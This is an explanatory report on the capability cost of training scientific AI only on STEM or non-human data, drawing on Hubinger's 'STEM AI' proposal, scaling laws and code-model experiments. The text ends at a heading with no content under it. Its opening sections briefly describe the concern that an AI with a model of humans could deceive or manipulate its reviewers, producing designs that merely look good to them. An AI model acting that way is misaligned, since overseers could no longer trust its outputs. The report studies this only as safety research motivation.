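# The capability cost of training scientific AI without general or human-generated data

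## What would be excluded, and how the cost is measured

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers usually train one on an enormous amount of human writing, including web pages, books, news, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. Some AI safety proposals would train powerful scientific systems only on science, mathematics and code, leaving out general text and data about people. Proponents hope that a system that knows little about people can still do valuable research and will be less able to deceive or manipulate anyone. But the exclusion may also make the system worse at science. How much worse matters because developers are unlikely to adopt a safety measure that leaves them far behind competitors who skip it.

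### The STEM AI proposal

Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, named the idea "STEM AI". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems from science, engineering or mathematics. Developers would also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that it considers nothing outside those problems.

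The training data excludes humans because a model with no detailed picture of human behaviour should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger takes this argument from a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about auditing. If an AI designs a city's transit system without a model of its human reviewers, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. An AI that does model the reviewers may have found a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people is close to a system that manipulates people.

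In the same essay, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that avoiding human models is difficult, since even an abstract puzzle contains traces of the person who set it. They also raise the possibility that modelling humans is the best way to perform well on some tasks, because the parts of human thinking that developers want to copy may come with information about human preferences. The essay gives no figure for this.

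Hubinger judges each of his eleven proposals partly on two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for, which it might not do even if the method is training-competitive.

He leaves the training competitiveness of STEM AI open because he thinks it depends on how hard STEM problems are for machine learning compared with fields such as language or robotics. He cites progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but says it "remains to be seen" how well those techniques will scale to difficult problems. (He was writing in May 2020, when his example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2.) He calls performance competitiveness perhaps "one of the biggest sticking points", since a system that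 handles only STEM problems has far fewer uses. He allows that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, in which case the narrow system would be enough. But it would be no help with alignment research, because its safety depends on its not thinking about humans.

Hubinger's verdicts compare STEM with other fields, but he does not discuss whether training only on STEM data makes a model worse at STEM itself. A STEM AI is not meant to write sales letters, but if it proved fewer theorems because its training data included no ordinary prose, it would fail on both counts, getting weaker results for the same budget or needing a bigger budget for the same results.

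### Four exclusions

The table gives four versions of "only science," from mildest to most severe. Each version excludes roughly what the versions above it exclude, and more.

| Exclusion | What goes | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | Ordinary web pages: forums, news, shops, blogs | Books, reference works, papers, textbooks, code |
| All natural language outside science | Fiction, history, biography, everyday conversation | Scientific prose, mathematics in words, code |
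| All natural language | Every sentence in English or any other human language | Formulas, code without comments, computer-checkable proofs, molecule and protein sequences, measurements |
| All human-generated data | Formulas, code and proofs that people wrote | Simulations, problems that a program generates, raw instrument readings |

Hubinger does not specify which of these he means, since a physics problem in English and a bare equation are both abstract science problems. But his reason for the proposal favours the stricter versions, because scientific prose includes medicine and psychology, and every paper is an example of someone trying to persuade others. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI that learns in a procedurally generated virtual world is much less likely to form models of people than one that learns from human text and video. Training in such a world comes close to excluding all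 human-generated data.

Some data fall between the rows. Nobody wrote the sequence of a protein, but people decided which proteins to sequence. Text from an existing language model has no human author either, yet the model learned to write from human authors. (Deleting chosen subjects from an otherwise broad collection is a separate and gentler strategy.)

Evidence about excluding one kind of data does not settle what happens when another is excluded. A model that does just as well at mathematics without web pages may have learned its English from textbooks, so the result doesn't show how it would do with no English at all. Similarly, if a model trained without natural language does badly, adding textbooks might have been enough to fix it, so the result doesn't show that web pages are needed. At most, the loss in capability under a looser rule gives a minimum for the loss under a stricter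 one. The stricter rule allows only a subset of the data, so the best possible result under it cannot be better on the same task and budget. But the measured loss is a reliable minimum only if researchers have found the best data mixture under each rule, which takes many training runs.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which current models have billions or more. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more likely. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical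 probability of about 13.5% for the correct token.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of this process. General pretraining uses a broad mixture of human text, while a domain-restricted model gets all of its training data from chosen fields such as mathematics, code or biology. Developers can train a specialised model from scratch, starting from random parameters, or they can give an existing general model further training on data from one field, which is called continued pretraining. Continued pretraining does not produce a domain-restricted model, because the model has already been trained on general text. Transfer occurs when training on one kind of data improves performance on another, and the case against narrow training depends largely on how much transfer general text provides.

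After initial training, post-training shapes how the model uses what it learned. Developers train it on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A strict exclusion would also have to cover post-training, since human examples and human ratings are data about people. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods might still be usable if an algorithm with no human involvement supplied the feedback.

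### Compute, data and the 20-to-1 rule

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted formulas, now known as scaling laws, that predict loss from the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computation used. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large differences in resources.

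The same paper contains the standard estimate of training cost. To make a prediction, the model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

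For a fixed C, then, a developer has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods fits the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Minimising L while holding 6ND fixed gives the best N and D for each compute budget. In all three methods, the best N and D grow in roughly equal proportion as the budget increases. The estimated compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one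 with 10 billion.

For anyone who wants to exclude data, the rule has an awkward consequence. Put N = D/20 into the cost formula and C comes to 0.3D². If an exclusion halves the available tokens, the largest compute-optimal training run shrinks to a quarter. Narrow training can therefore hurt in two separate ways, by leaving less data and by removing whatever the lost data would have taught. (Whether science has enough text for a very large model is a question of its own.)

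The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the near-constant ratio to α and β being almost equal, which is not guaranteed for every kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code and again found that parameters and tokens should grow together. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on filtered web text, whichever selection method was used. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), the best ratio for models of molecules falls steadily as compute grows, though the runs used only 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations. The best ratio also depends on the goal. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) finds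 that accuracy on reasoning peaks near 20 tokens per parameter, while memorisation keeps improving as the ratio falls.

Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenisers can produce very different counts from the same page. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with the tokeniser, while the best number of *bytes* per parameter hardly changes. Comparing token counts between English prose and, say, chemical formulas therefore needs some care.

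Actual practice has moved far from the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher, large models from before 2022, had only 1 to 2 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B had about 1,900. Developers deliberately overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 257 base models and reports a median of about 1,040 training tokens per parameter, including repeats, for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model trains on about 7 trillion tokens, compared with 140 billion under the 20-to-1 rule. An exclusion that seems to leave enough data under that rule may therefore leave much less than competitors use.

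### Three kinds of evidence

The cleanest way to measure what a body of data contributes to a model's performance is to change only the training mixture. Researchers train several models with the same design, size and compute on different selections of text, then test them all on the same material. Any reliable difference in the results is then due to the data. Random variation between runs can be very small. When Huang and colleagues repeated runs of a 134-million-parameter model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was at most 0.0014.

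The result of such an experiment depends on what the researchers hold fixed, and two reasonable designs can give opposite answers. If total tokens stay the same, removing web text makes room for more scientific text, and the experiment tests which is the better use of compute. If the amount of scientific text stays the same and web text is added to it, the experiment tests whether general text still helps once the available scientific text has been used, but the model trained on both also gets more training.

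A controlled comparison can still mislead if the models are tested on different text. The floor E varies between kinds of text, so a model with a low loss on code isn't necessarily better than one with a higher loss on novels. Both must be tested on the same held-out text. Tuning can also distort the results. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with parameters growing as C to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.5 and attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments as training goes on) for runs of every length. Similarly, training settings that suit general text could handicap a science-only model. These comparisons are also expensive because every mixture needs its own training run, and most such experiments are small.

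Researchers can vary the starting point instead of the data, by running the same in-domain training once from random parameters and once from a model that has already had general pretraining. The gap between the two results is the most direct measure of transfer, meaning how much the general pretraining helped in that field. But the pretrained model has had more compute in total, which is a fair advantage only if the general model already exists and using it requires no extra resources. General text also usually contains some science and code, so part of the gap may come from extra in-domain data rather than transfer.

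The weakest evidence comes from comparing the test scores of a released science model and a released general model. The two normally differ in size, compute and post-training as well as data, so the scores alone are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed to the difference.

Splitting the same compute differently between parameters and training data can apparently change a general model's benchmark score by several points. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and comparing it with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The two models used equal compute, essentially the same architecture and text from the same collection. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which was 7.6 points higher than Gopher. The models were not perfectly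 matched, since they also differed in the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the tokeniser and the weights on different sources. Chinchilla's higher average also hides worse results than Gopher's in college mathematics and formal logic, which matter for science. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that a model trained on four times the data may have seen more of the test material.

A typical science model and a typical general model differ much more than Chinchilla and Gopher do. Still, unlike small experiments, a finished domain-restricted system can show that the level of ability it reaches is attainable without the excluded data, whatever else went into the system. A poor result is much harder to interpret, because it may only mean that nobody spent enough money on the narrow approach.

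## How much English text is worth to a Python model

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) compared models trained on Python from random parameters with models trained on Python after general pretraining, and expressed the difference as an amount of code. The team chose Python because it overlaps a little with English, in comments and function names, but is still very different. A STEM AI would presumably still train on code, so the result gives a first idea of how much extra code it would need to make up for the missing English text.

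### Effective data transferred

The models were transformers, the standard design for language models, and were trained in one of three ways. Some trained only on Python. Others trained first on 24 billion characters of English from web pages, Wikipedia and books, then on Python. A third group started with an equal mix of English and code in other programming languages, mostly C, C++, Java and JavaScript, before training on Python. The Python dataset contained 22 billion characters from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 3% reserved for testing. Model sizes and amounts of Python each spanned about four orders of magnitude, and the largest models had roughly a billion parameters. Each run continued until further training stopped helping.

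A model pretrained on English reaches a certain loss after further training on D_F characters of Python. (Hernandez and colleagues call this second stage fine-tuning, but it is a form of continued pretraining.) A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach the same loss, and the extra amount is called the effective data transferred, or D_T. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about 1,000 times D_F, so pretraining on English was worth about 300 million characters of Python.

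Where Python was scarce, a simple power law described the results well:

D_T = k · (D_F)ᵅ · Nᵝ

N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. (This α and β have nothing to do with the exponents in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss.)

| Pretraining before Python | k | α | β |
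|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

With β at 0.38, a model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much effective data from the same English. With α at 0.18, ten times more Python raises D_T by a factor of only 1.5. Pretraining therefore helps most, relative to the Python already available, when a large model has very little Python. The fit can be inaccurate at individual points. For the 40-million-parameter model above, the formula gives a D_T of about 475 times D_F, roughly half the measured value.

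Hernandez and colleagues estimated D(N), the amount of Python that brings a model of size N within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. Python is scarce when D_F is less than a tenth of D(N), and the formula fits in that range. Beyond it the formula breaks down, more badly for models pretrained on other code than for those pretrained only on English.

### A worked example

For a model with a billion parameters and 100 million characters of Python, N^0.38 is about 2,630 and D_F^0.18 is about 27.5. Multiplying these two values together and by k gives a D_T of roughly 1.4 billion characters, so English pretraining is worth about 14 times the Python the developer has. The same calculation for the half-code mixture gives 3.2 billion characters.

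As the developer collects more Python, D_F grows faster than D_T and overtakes it. The two are equal at about 2.5 billion characters for the billion-parameter model, and at about 20 billion for a 100-billion-parameter model. These break-even points extrapolate a law that Hernandez and colleagues fitted only where data were scarce, and the team never trained a model of the larger size. The figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

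For comparison, the 20-to-1 rule would give the billion-parameter model 20 billion tokens, or around 60 billion characters if a token of code averages three characters. Extrapolating the formula that far gives a D_T of a little over 4 billion characters, which is about 7% extra data. If the law held there, a developer with enough Python for a compute-optimal run would lose little by training without English text.

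### Why model size and data supply both matter

With a fixed supply of domain data, text is worth more as models grow. When Hernandez and colleagues trained larger and larger models from scratch on the same small set of Python, the models eventually stopped improving. Models pretrained on text kept improving with size, though more slowly than they would have with plenty of data. A science-only developer who was short of data would fall further behind developers who pretrain on text as models grew.

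If domain data grow in proportion to model size, the relative worth of text falls instead. The ratio of D_T to D_F then scales as N to the power 0.38 + 0.18 − 1, or −0.44. In the example above, the ratio would drop from 14 to 5 with ten times the parameters and ten times the Python, and to 1.8 after another tenfold increase in both. To keep the ratio constant, the developer would need about 2.9 times as much Python for every tenfold increase in model size. Whether a science-only developer could collect data faster than that depends on how much scientific text exists.

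Still, these figures probably overstate by a good deal what a scientific system would lose by excluding English, because the from-scratch models were trained only on Python. A STEM AI could also train on other programming languages, mathematics and perhaps scientific papers. The half-code mixture prepared models for Python better than English alone did, though by less than Hernandez and colleagues had expected. They did not pretrain any models on other code without English, so their results don't measure how much English adds when those substitutes are available.

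Before any training on Python, the larger text-only models did about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether stray Python in the web text explained this, Hernandez and colleagues mixed in a further 0.3% of Python. If the earlier result had come only from that much stray Python, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from English.

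That conclusion seems a little too strong. The same numbers imply that a small amount of Python mixed into English counts for about 3.5 times its own length. If so, stray Python making up only 0.09% of the text might have been enough to produce the original result. In that case, English would still help by making the stray Python more effective, but it would not teach Python on its own.

### Ossification

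The smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained on English once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining can leave the parameters in a state from which later training does not fully recover.

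They take this as evidence that a developer with unlimited data is better off training entirely on the field of interest. But they made little effort to fix the problem. They reused training settings from earlier work on English, and they acknowledge that better settings might have helped the pretrained models catch up and that large models may behave differently.

Some newer evidence suggests that the effect is not confined to tiny models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model for one human language from scratch with continuing from a general multilingual model. The multilingual start was better at first, but for models with 2 billion parameters, training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The paper does not explain the crossover.

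The compute needed to reach that crossover rose as N to the power 1.65. Since compute is 6ND, the number of tokens rises as N to the power 0.65, so a general starting point stays useful for longer in a larger model, but for fewer tokens per parameter. At 2 billion parameters the crossover came at 72 to 142 tokens per parameter. That is well above the 20-to-1 rule and well below the median in Huang and colleagues' survey. (French and Swahili are not Python, of course, and as Longpre and colleagues point out, a base model with a different mixture or longer training would move the crossover.)

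Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report a related problem with a nearly opposite explanation. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after post-training if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. In their account, long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to later changes, so further training does more damage, whereas in ossification the parameters change too little.

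Two well-known code models give conflicting evidence on whether English still helps when code is abundant. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on 159 gigabytes of code. To the developers' surprise, starting from a pretrained GPT model brought no improvement, although training converged faster. The stretched formula happens to be consistent with this result, since D_T is only about 8% of D_F for the largest Codex model.

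*Code Llama* (2023) found a much larger benefit. The developers trained Llama 2, a general model, on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly code. They also trained an identical 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same mixture. Code Llama reached that model's final loss with 240 billion fewer tokens, whereas the stretched formula would have predicted a difference of roughly 5 billion. Llama 2's pretraining had already included 80 billion tokens of code, which explains some of the difference. That pretraining also totalled 2 trillion tokens, vastly more than the 24 billion characters in the 2021 experiment. The formula from Hernandez and colleagues has no term for the amount of pretraining, because they fitted it to models with the same pretraining text.

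### Barnett's transfer gap

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, varied the amount of pretraining instead of the model's size. He worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and used one 2.8-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. He took 15 copies, from about 0.5 billion to 300 billion tokens into general pretraining, and trained each one further on small samples from five datasets. To the resulting losses he fitted a formula that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models:

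L(p, f) = (A · p⁻ᵅ + G) · f⁻ᵝ + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the loss floor for the new data. As p grows, the term A · p⁻ᵅ shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. G therefore sets how much error remains after unlimited general pretraining, and only data from the new field can reduce that error. When G is small, general pretraining can remove much of the error.

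| New data | Transfer gap G | 95% interval for G | Fine-tuning exponent β | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers from arXiv | 0.166 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.059 | 1.758 |
| Cat genome | 0.548 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.228 | 2.677 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.44–0.86 | 0.159 | 1.373 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.95–1.98 | 0.126 | 1.367 |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 2.34–3.05 | 0.123 | 0.538 |

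For the mathematics papers, in-domain data hardly matter once pretraining is long enough. With p set to infinity in the formula, increasing the new data from 10 to 1,100 tokens lowers the loss by about 0.035 for mathematics and by 0.44 for the statistics textbook. But this is a poor measure of how far English alone prepares a model for mathematics, because Pythia's training collection, the Pile, includes many arXiv papers. Barnett chose papers that appeared after the collection's cutoff, so the model had probably not seen them, but it had seen many others like them.

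The cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook, although Barnett had expected the genome's gap to be large. He attributes the result to the genome's high floor of 2.677, which suggests that the sequence contains little structure the model could learn. A dataset of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason, since a model only has to learn that the digits are random. A small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can learn much about the data from English. The genome results were also the most erratic of the five.

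The fine-tuning sets held only 10 to 1,100 tokens, or about two pages of text at most. No model will learn much biology from 1,100 tokens of DNA, and the fitted floor may reflect the sample size as much as the genome. These results therefore don't establish that English is good preparation for biology.

The formula is also less certain than its narrow intervals suggest. Barnett tested several versions by fitting them to part of the fictional-encyclopedia results and predicting the rest. A version with no floor E predicted almost exactly as well as the one he used, so different splits of the loss between G and E can fit that dataset about equally well. He studied only one model size and warns against extrapolating to much larger models. He speculates that larger models have smaller transfer gaps, which would fit the increase in D_T with model size in the 2021 experiment.

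### Later work on effective data

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with current models and training methods. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the idea of effective data to choose fine-tuning mixtures, making D_T depend on the amount of data from other fields. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits scaling laws to code and natural language. The older constants are still the only ones available for transfer from text to Python, and they come from models far smaller than today's.

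The most useful modern update, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026), compares training methods. It trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from a target field and the rest were general web text filtered to remove code. Standard fine-tuning would need 9.92 times as much code data, or 6.37 times as much mathematics data, to match a method that used a single learning-rate schedule across the general and target data and sharply reduced the rate at the end, while the model trained on the target data.

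This gain came from a better schedule with no new data. Kotha and Liang had no from-scratch group, so their figures do not measure the total value of web text. The figures still make it hard to trust the 2021 value of k to within a factor of ten, because Hernandez and colleagues trained in two stages and tuned the second very little. Better tuning could also have helped the from-scratch models, so the correction to D_T might be smaller than these ratios.

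Results from training in two separate stages may understate the benefit of combining text and domain data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed a small specialised dataset into general pretraining from the start, repeating it 10 to 50 times. This gave better results in chemistry, music and mathematical proofs than saving all the specialised data for the end. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) mixed a pool of 100 million target-domain tokens with generic data and found that larger models still reached lower losses on the target domain, although they began to overfit sooner. This pattern, which was strongest for mathematics, is what the older law would predict for a fixed supply of domain data.

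Particle physics provides a case of transfer without text. Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. They pretrained some models on other simulated jets. Pretraining on ordinary jets alone lowered the loss but barely changed the best split of compute between model size and data. Adding jets from the decay of hypothetical particles had a much bigger effect, and larger models gained more from it. These jets were more varied and closer to the final task. The models had only 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters, but their pretraining data came from a physics simulator, which even the strictest exclusion of human-generated data would allow.

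## Code models trained with and without ordinary text

The 2021 transfer experiment used small models and relatively little code. *Scaling Laws for Code*, by Luo, Zheng and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology and three other institutions, describes a much larger experiment. The experiment tested whether adding ordinary text to the training data helps a developer who already has plenty of code.

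### Pure code against mixtures

Luo and colleagues trained 117 models from scratch on public code from GitHub. They report sizes from 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, although the largest model in their list of runs has 3.18 billion. Each model trained on between 2 and 128 billion tokens. They also repeated all 117 runs twice, once with 70% code and 30% ordinary text and once with 30% code and 70% text. They measured each model's loss on 6.3 million tokens of production code from a private codebase, after checking that none of it overlapped with the training data.

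To compare the three groups, the team fitted a scaling formula to each and plotted the predicted loss at chosen model sizes. At 0.94 billion parameters, pure code gave the lowest loss at every ratio of data to parameters.

This comparison favors text more than it appears to, because D counts only code tokens. For the same D, the 70/30 mixture contained 43% more tokens in total than the pure-code data, and the 30/70 mixture contained 3.3 times as many. The mixed models still predicted code less well, despite the extra text and compute. With equal total compute, the gap should be wider.

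In the models Luo and colleagues trained, the smallest of which had 201 million parameters, the curves show little or no benefit from text. Their formula predicts a clear benefit only for much smaller models. At 31.6 million parameters, it predicts that the 70/30 mixture beats pure code until there are nearly 300 code tokens per parameter, and that even the 30/70 mixture beats pure code below about 40 code tokens per parameter. At 173 million parameters, the predicted advantage almost vanishes. Luo and colleagues conclude that text is useful when compute or code is scarce and harmful otherwise.

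The team suggests that text regularises a small model, keeping it from fitting the quirks of limited data, but is a distraction for a large one. One might have expected the reverse, since a small model has less capacity for a second subject, and this is another reason not to rely heavily on the extrapolated curves.

The experiment did not test two important cases. The first is when code is scarce. Even the smallest run had 2 billion tokens of code, far more than in the cases where the transfer law predicts that English helps most. The second is training on general text first and code later, as many developers do. The experiment's mixtures kept the same proportions throughout training, but a model that finishes on code might keep some benefit from the text with less interference from it.

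### Code's higher compute-optimal ratio

For the pure-code runs, Luo and colleagues also fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for general text:

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.485 + 76.07/D^0.298

For general text, the two exponents are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio near 20 tokens per parameter. For code, the penalty for too little data shrinks much more slowly than the penalty for too few parameters, so a growing compute budget should go mostly into data. Minimising L at fixed compute C = 6ND gives a best number of tokens that grows as C^0.62 and a best number of parameters that grows as C^0.38. The best ratio is about 26 tokens per parameter at 10¹⁸ operations and about 200 at 5 × 10²¹.

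A more flexible formula fitted the runs better and predicted a best ratio of 150 for a budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ operations. The team tested this prediction with three more runs at that budget.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Code tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

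The run at 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, as predicted, but the loss varied little across ratios. Using 20 tokens per parameter raised it by only 1.2%, slightly less than using 424 did. By the formula above, the difference in loss between 20 and 150 is equivalent to very roughly 50% more compute.

Luo and colleagues think code models need so much data because code is repetitive. Programmers write the same patterns again and again, so a model soon learns the common ones and then needs a great deal more code to learn anything new. The researchers think choosing better code would help more than adding more of it.

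This makes a shortage of code more serious. The team's training set held 896 billion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a model with 45 billion parameters, but the code formula gives a best size of only about 3.4 billion. A developer could still train a bigger model on the same code, but less efficiently. If the mixture results hold at larger sizes, adding ordinary text won't make up for the shortage.

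Training on a second programming language might improve a code model. *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, a 2025 paper by Yang, Guo and colleagues, reports over 1,000 experiments. Some of them compared training twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of a second language. Adding the second language generally helped for six of the seven languages studied, and the largest gain came from adding C# to Java, which lowered the loss on Java by 20.5%. Python was the exception, since five of the six other languages slightly raised its loss. The experiments included no ordinary text, so a developer who excludes it could still use this kind of transfer.

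### The Qwen2.5-Coder mixtures

*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares three training mixtures of code, text and mathematics by benchmark scores instead of loss. The mixtures were tested on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of code models, during its development. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GSM8K is a set of school word problems. The last column also includes a Chinese exam and a test of everyday common sense.

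| Code / text / maths (%) | Common coding tests | BigCodeBench (coding) | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 10.3 | 23.8 | 42.8 | 37.3 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 26.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 48.9 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 48.3 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 55.0 |

Hui and colleagues write that the 70/20/10 mixture beat the others, including those with more code. They suggest that text and mathematics may improve coding once there is enough of them. But their own coding scores don't show this. Pure code was ahead of the 70/20/10 mixture by 1.5 points on the common coding tests and by 2.0 points on BigCodeBench. The mixture won on the overall average, which consists mostly of tests of mathematics and general knowledge. (The published average for pure code is 31.3, but the seven scores actually average 37.3, which is still the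 lowest of the three.)

The suggestion fits the comparison between the two mixtures, because the one with more text and mathematics was better at coding. Oddly, though, the score on common coding tests fell by 6.5 points when a little text and mathematics was added, then recovered by 5.0 points when more was added. With only one score per mixture, chance could explain some of that.

The coding results are consistent with Luo and colleagues' finding that pure code is at least as good. But excluding text and mathematics lowers the scores in the other columns, with GSM8K dropping from 64.5 to 23.8. That would be a serious loss for a scientific system, but Hui and colleagues changed text and mathematics together, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the loss comes from excluding ordinary text.

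It is also unclear whether the three test models were trained from scratch. The finished Qwen2.5-Coder models came from continued pretraining of the general Qwen2.5 models, and Hui and colleagues do not say whether the test models did too. The pure-code model scored 42.8 on MMLU, which is suspiciously high for a model trained only on code, since guessing would score about 25. If it did start from a general model, the experiment only tests the effect of dropping text late in training.

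Later developers have chosen similar proportions. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports that Mify-Coder's developers chose 78% code, 12% text and 10% mathematics after testing. But they took their starting ratios from Qwen2.5-Coder and another existing model, so this is weak confirmation.

### Starting from a general model

The older comparisons changed the starting point and kept the later training data the same. The Codex team expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, because they planned to test Codex with English instructions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that starting from GPT-3 brought no final benefit, and suggests this was because the Python dataset was so large. The paper does not specify whether the benefit was judged by loss or by problems solved.

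*Code Llama* reports a more favourable result for starting from a model trained on general text, though only in training loss. The model that started this way matched the final loss of one trained from scratch with 240 billion fewer tokens, nearly half of the scratch model's training, and the gap was still growing when training ended. Strictly excluding general text would rule out this head start.

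The scratch model also trained on some ordinary text, although the paper's introduction describes it as trained on code alone. Its mixture was 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text, which is about 35 billion of the 500 billion training tokens. The comparison therefore measures what Llama 2's earlier training adds to a model that already has some ordinary text.

*DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports benchmark scores for its model trained from scratch, which the previous two papers do not. Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained this 6.7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them source code. They later trained a general DeepSeek model of similar size on another 2 trillion tokens, 70% of them source code, and called the result v1.5.

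| Test | From scratch | From a general model (v1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 60.6% | 60.4% |
| HumanEval, after post-training | 66.1% | 64.1% |
| MBPP, after post-training | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| MATH, solved by writing programs | 19.2% | 24.7% |
| MMLU | 36.6% | 49.1% |

The model with the general start was slightly worse at coding and clearly better at mathematics and general knowledge. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the most effective code models are those built on strong general ones, because a model has to understand instructions written in ordinary language. This is plausible, but their coding scores are slight evidence against it.

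The two models differed in more than their starting point. The second stage of v1.5 included text about mathematics, dropped the exercise of filling in missing code, and contained about 1.4 trillion tokens of source code, compared with 1.74 trillion for the scratch model. Starting from a general model may have partly made up for the smaller amount of code. DeepSeek evidently thought the approach worthwhile, since its next code model, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), also built on a general model.

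### Why loss and programming tests can disagree

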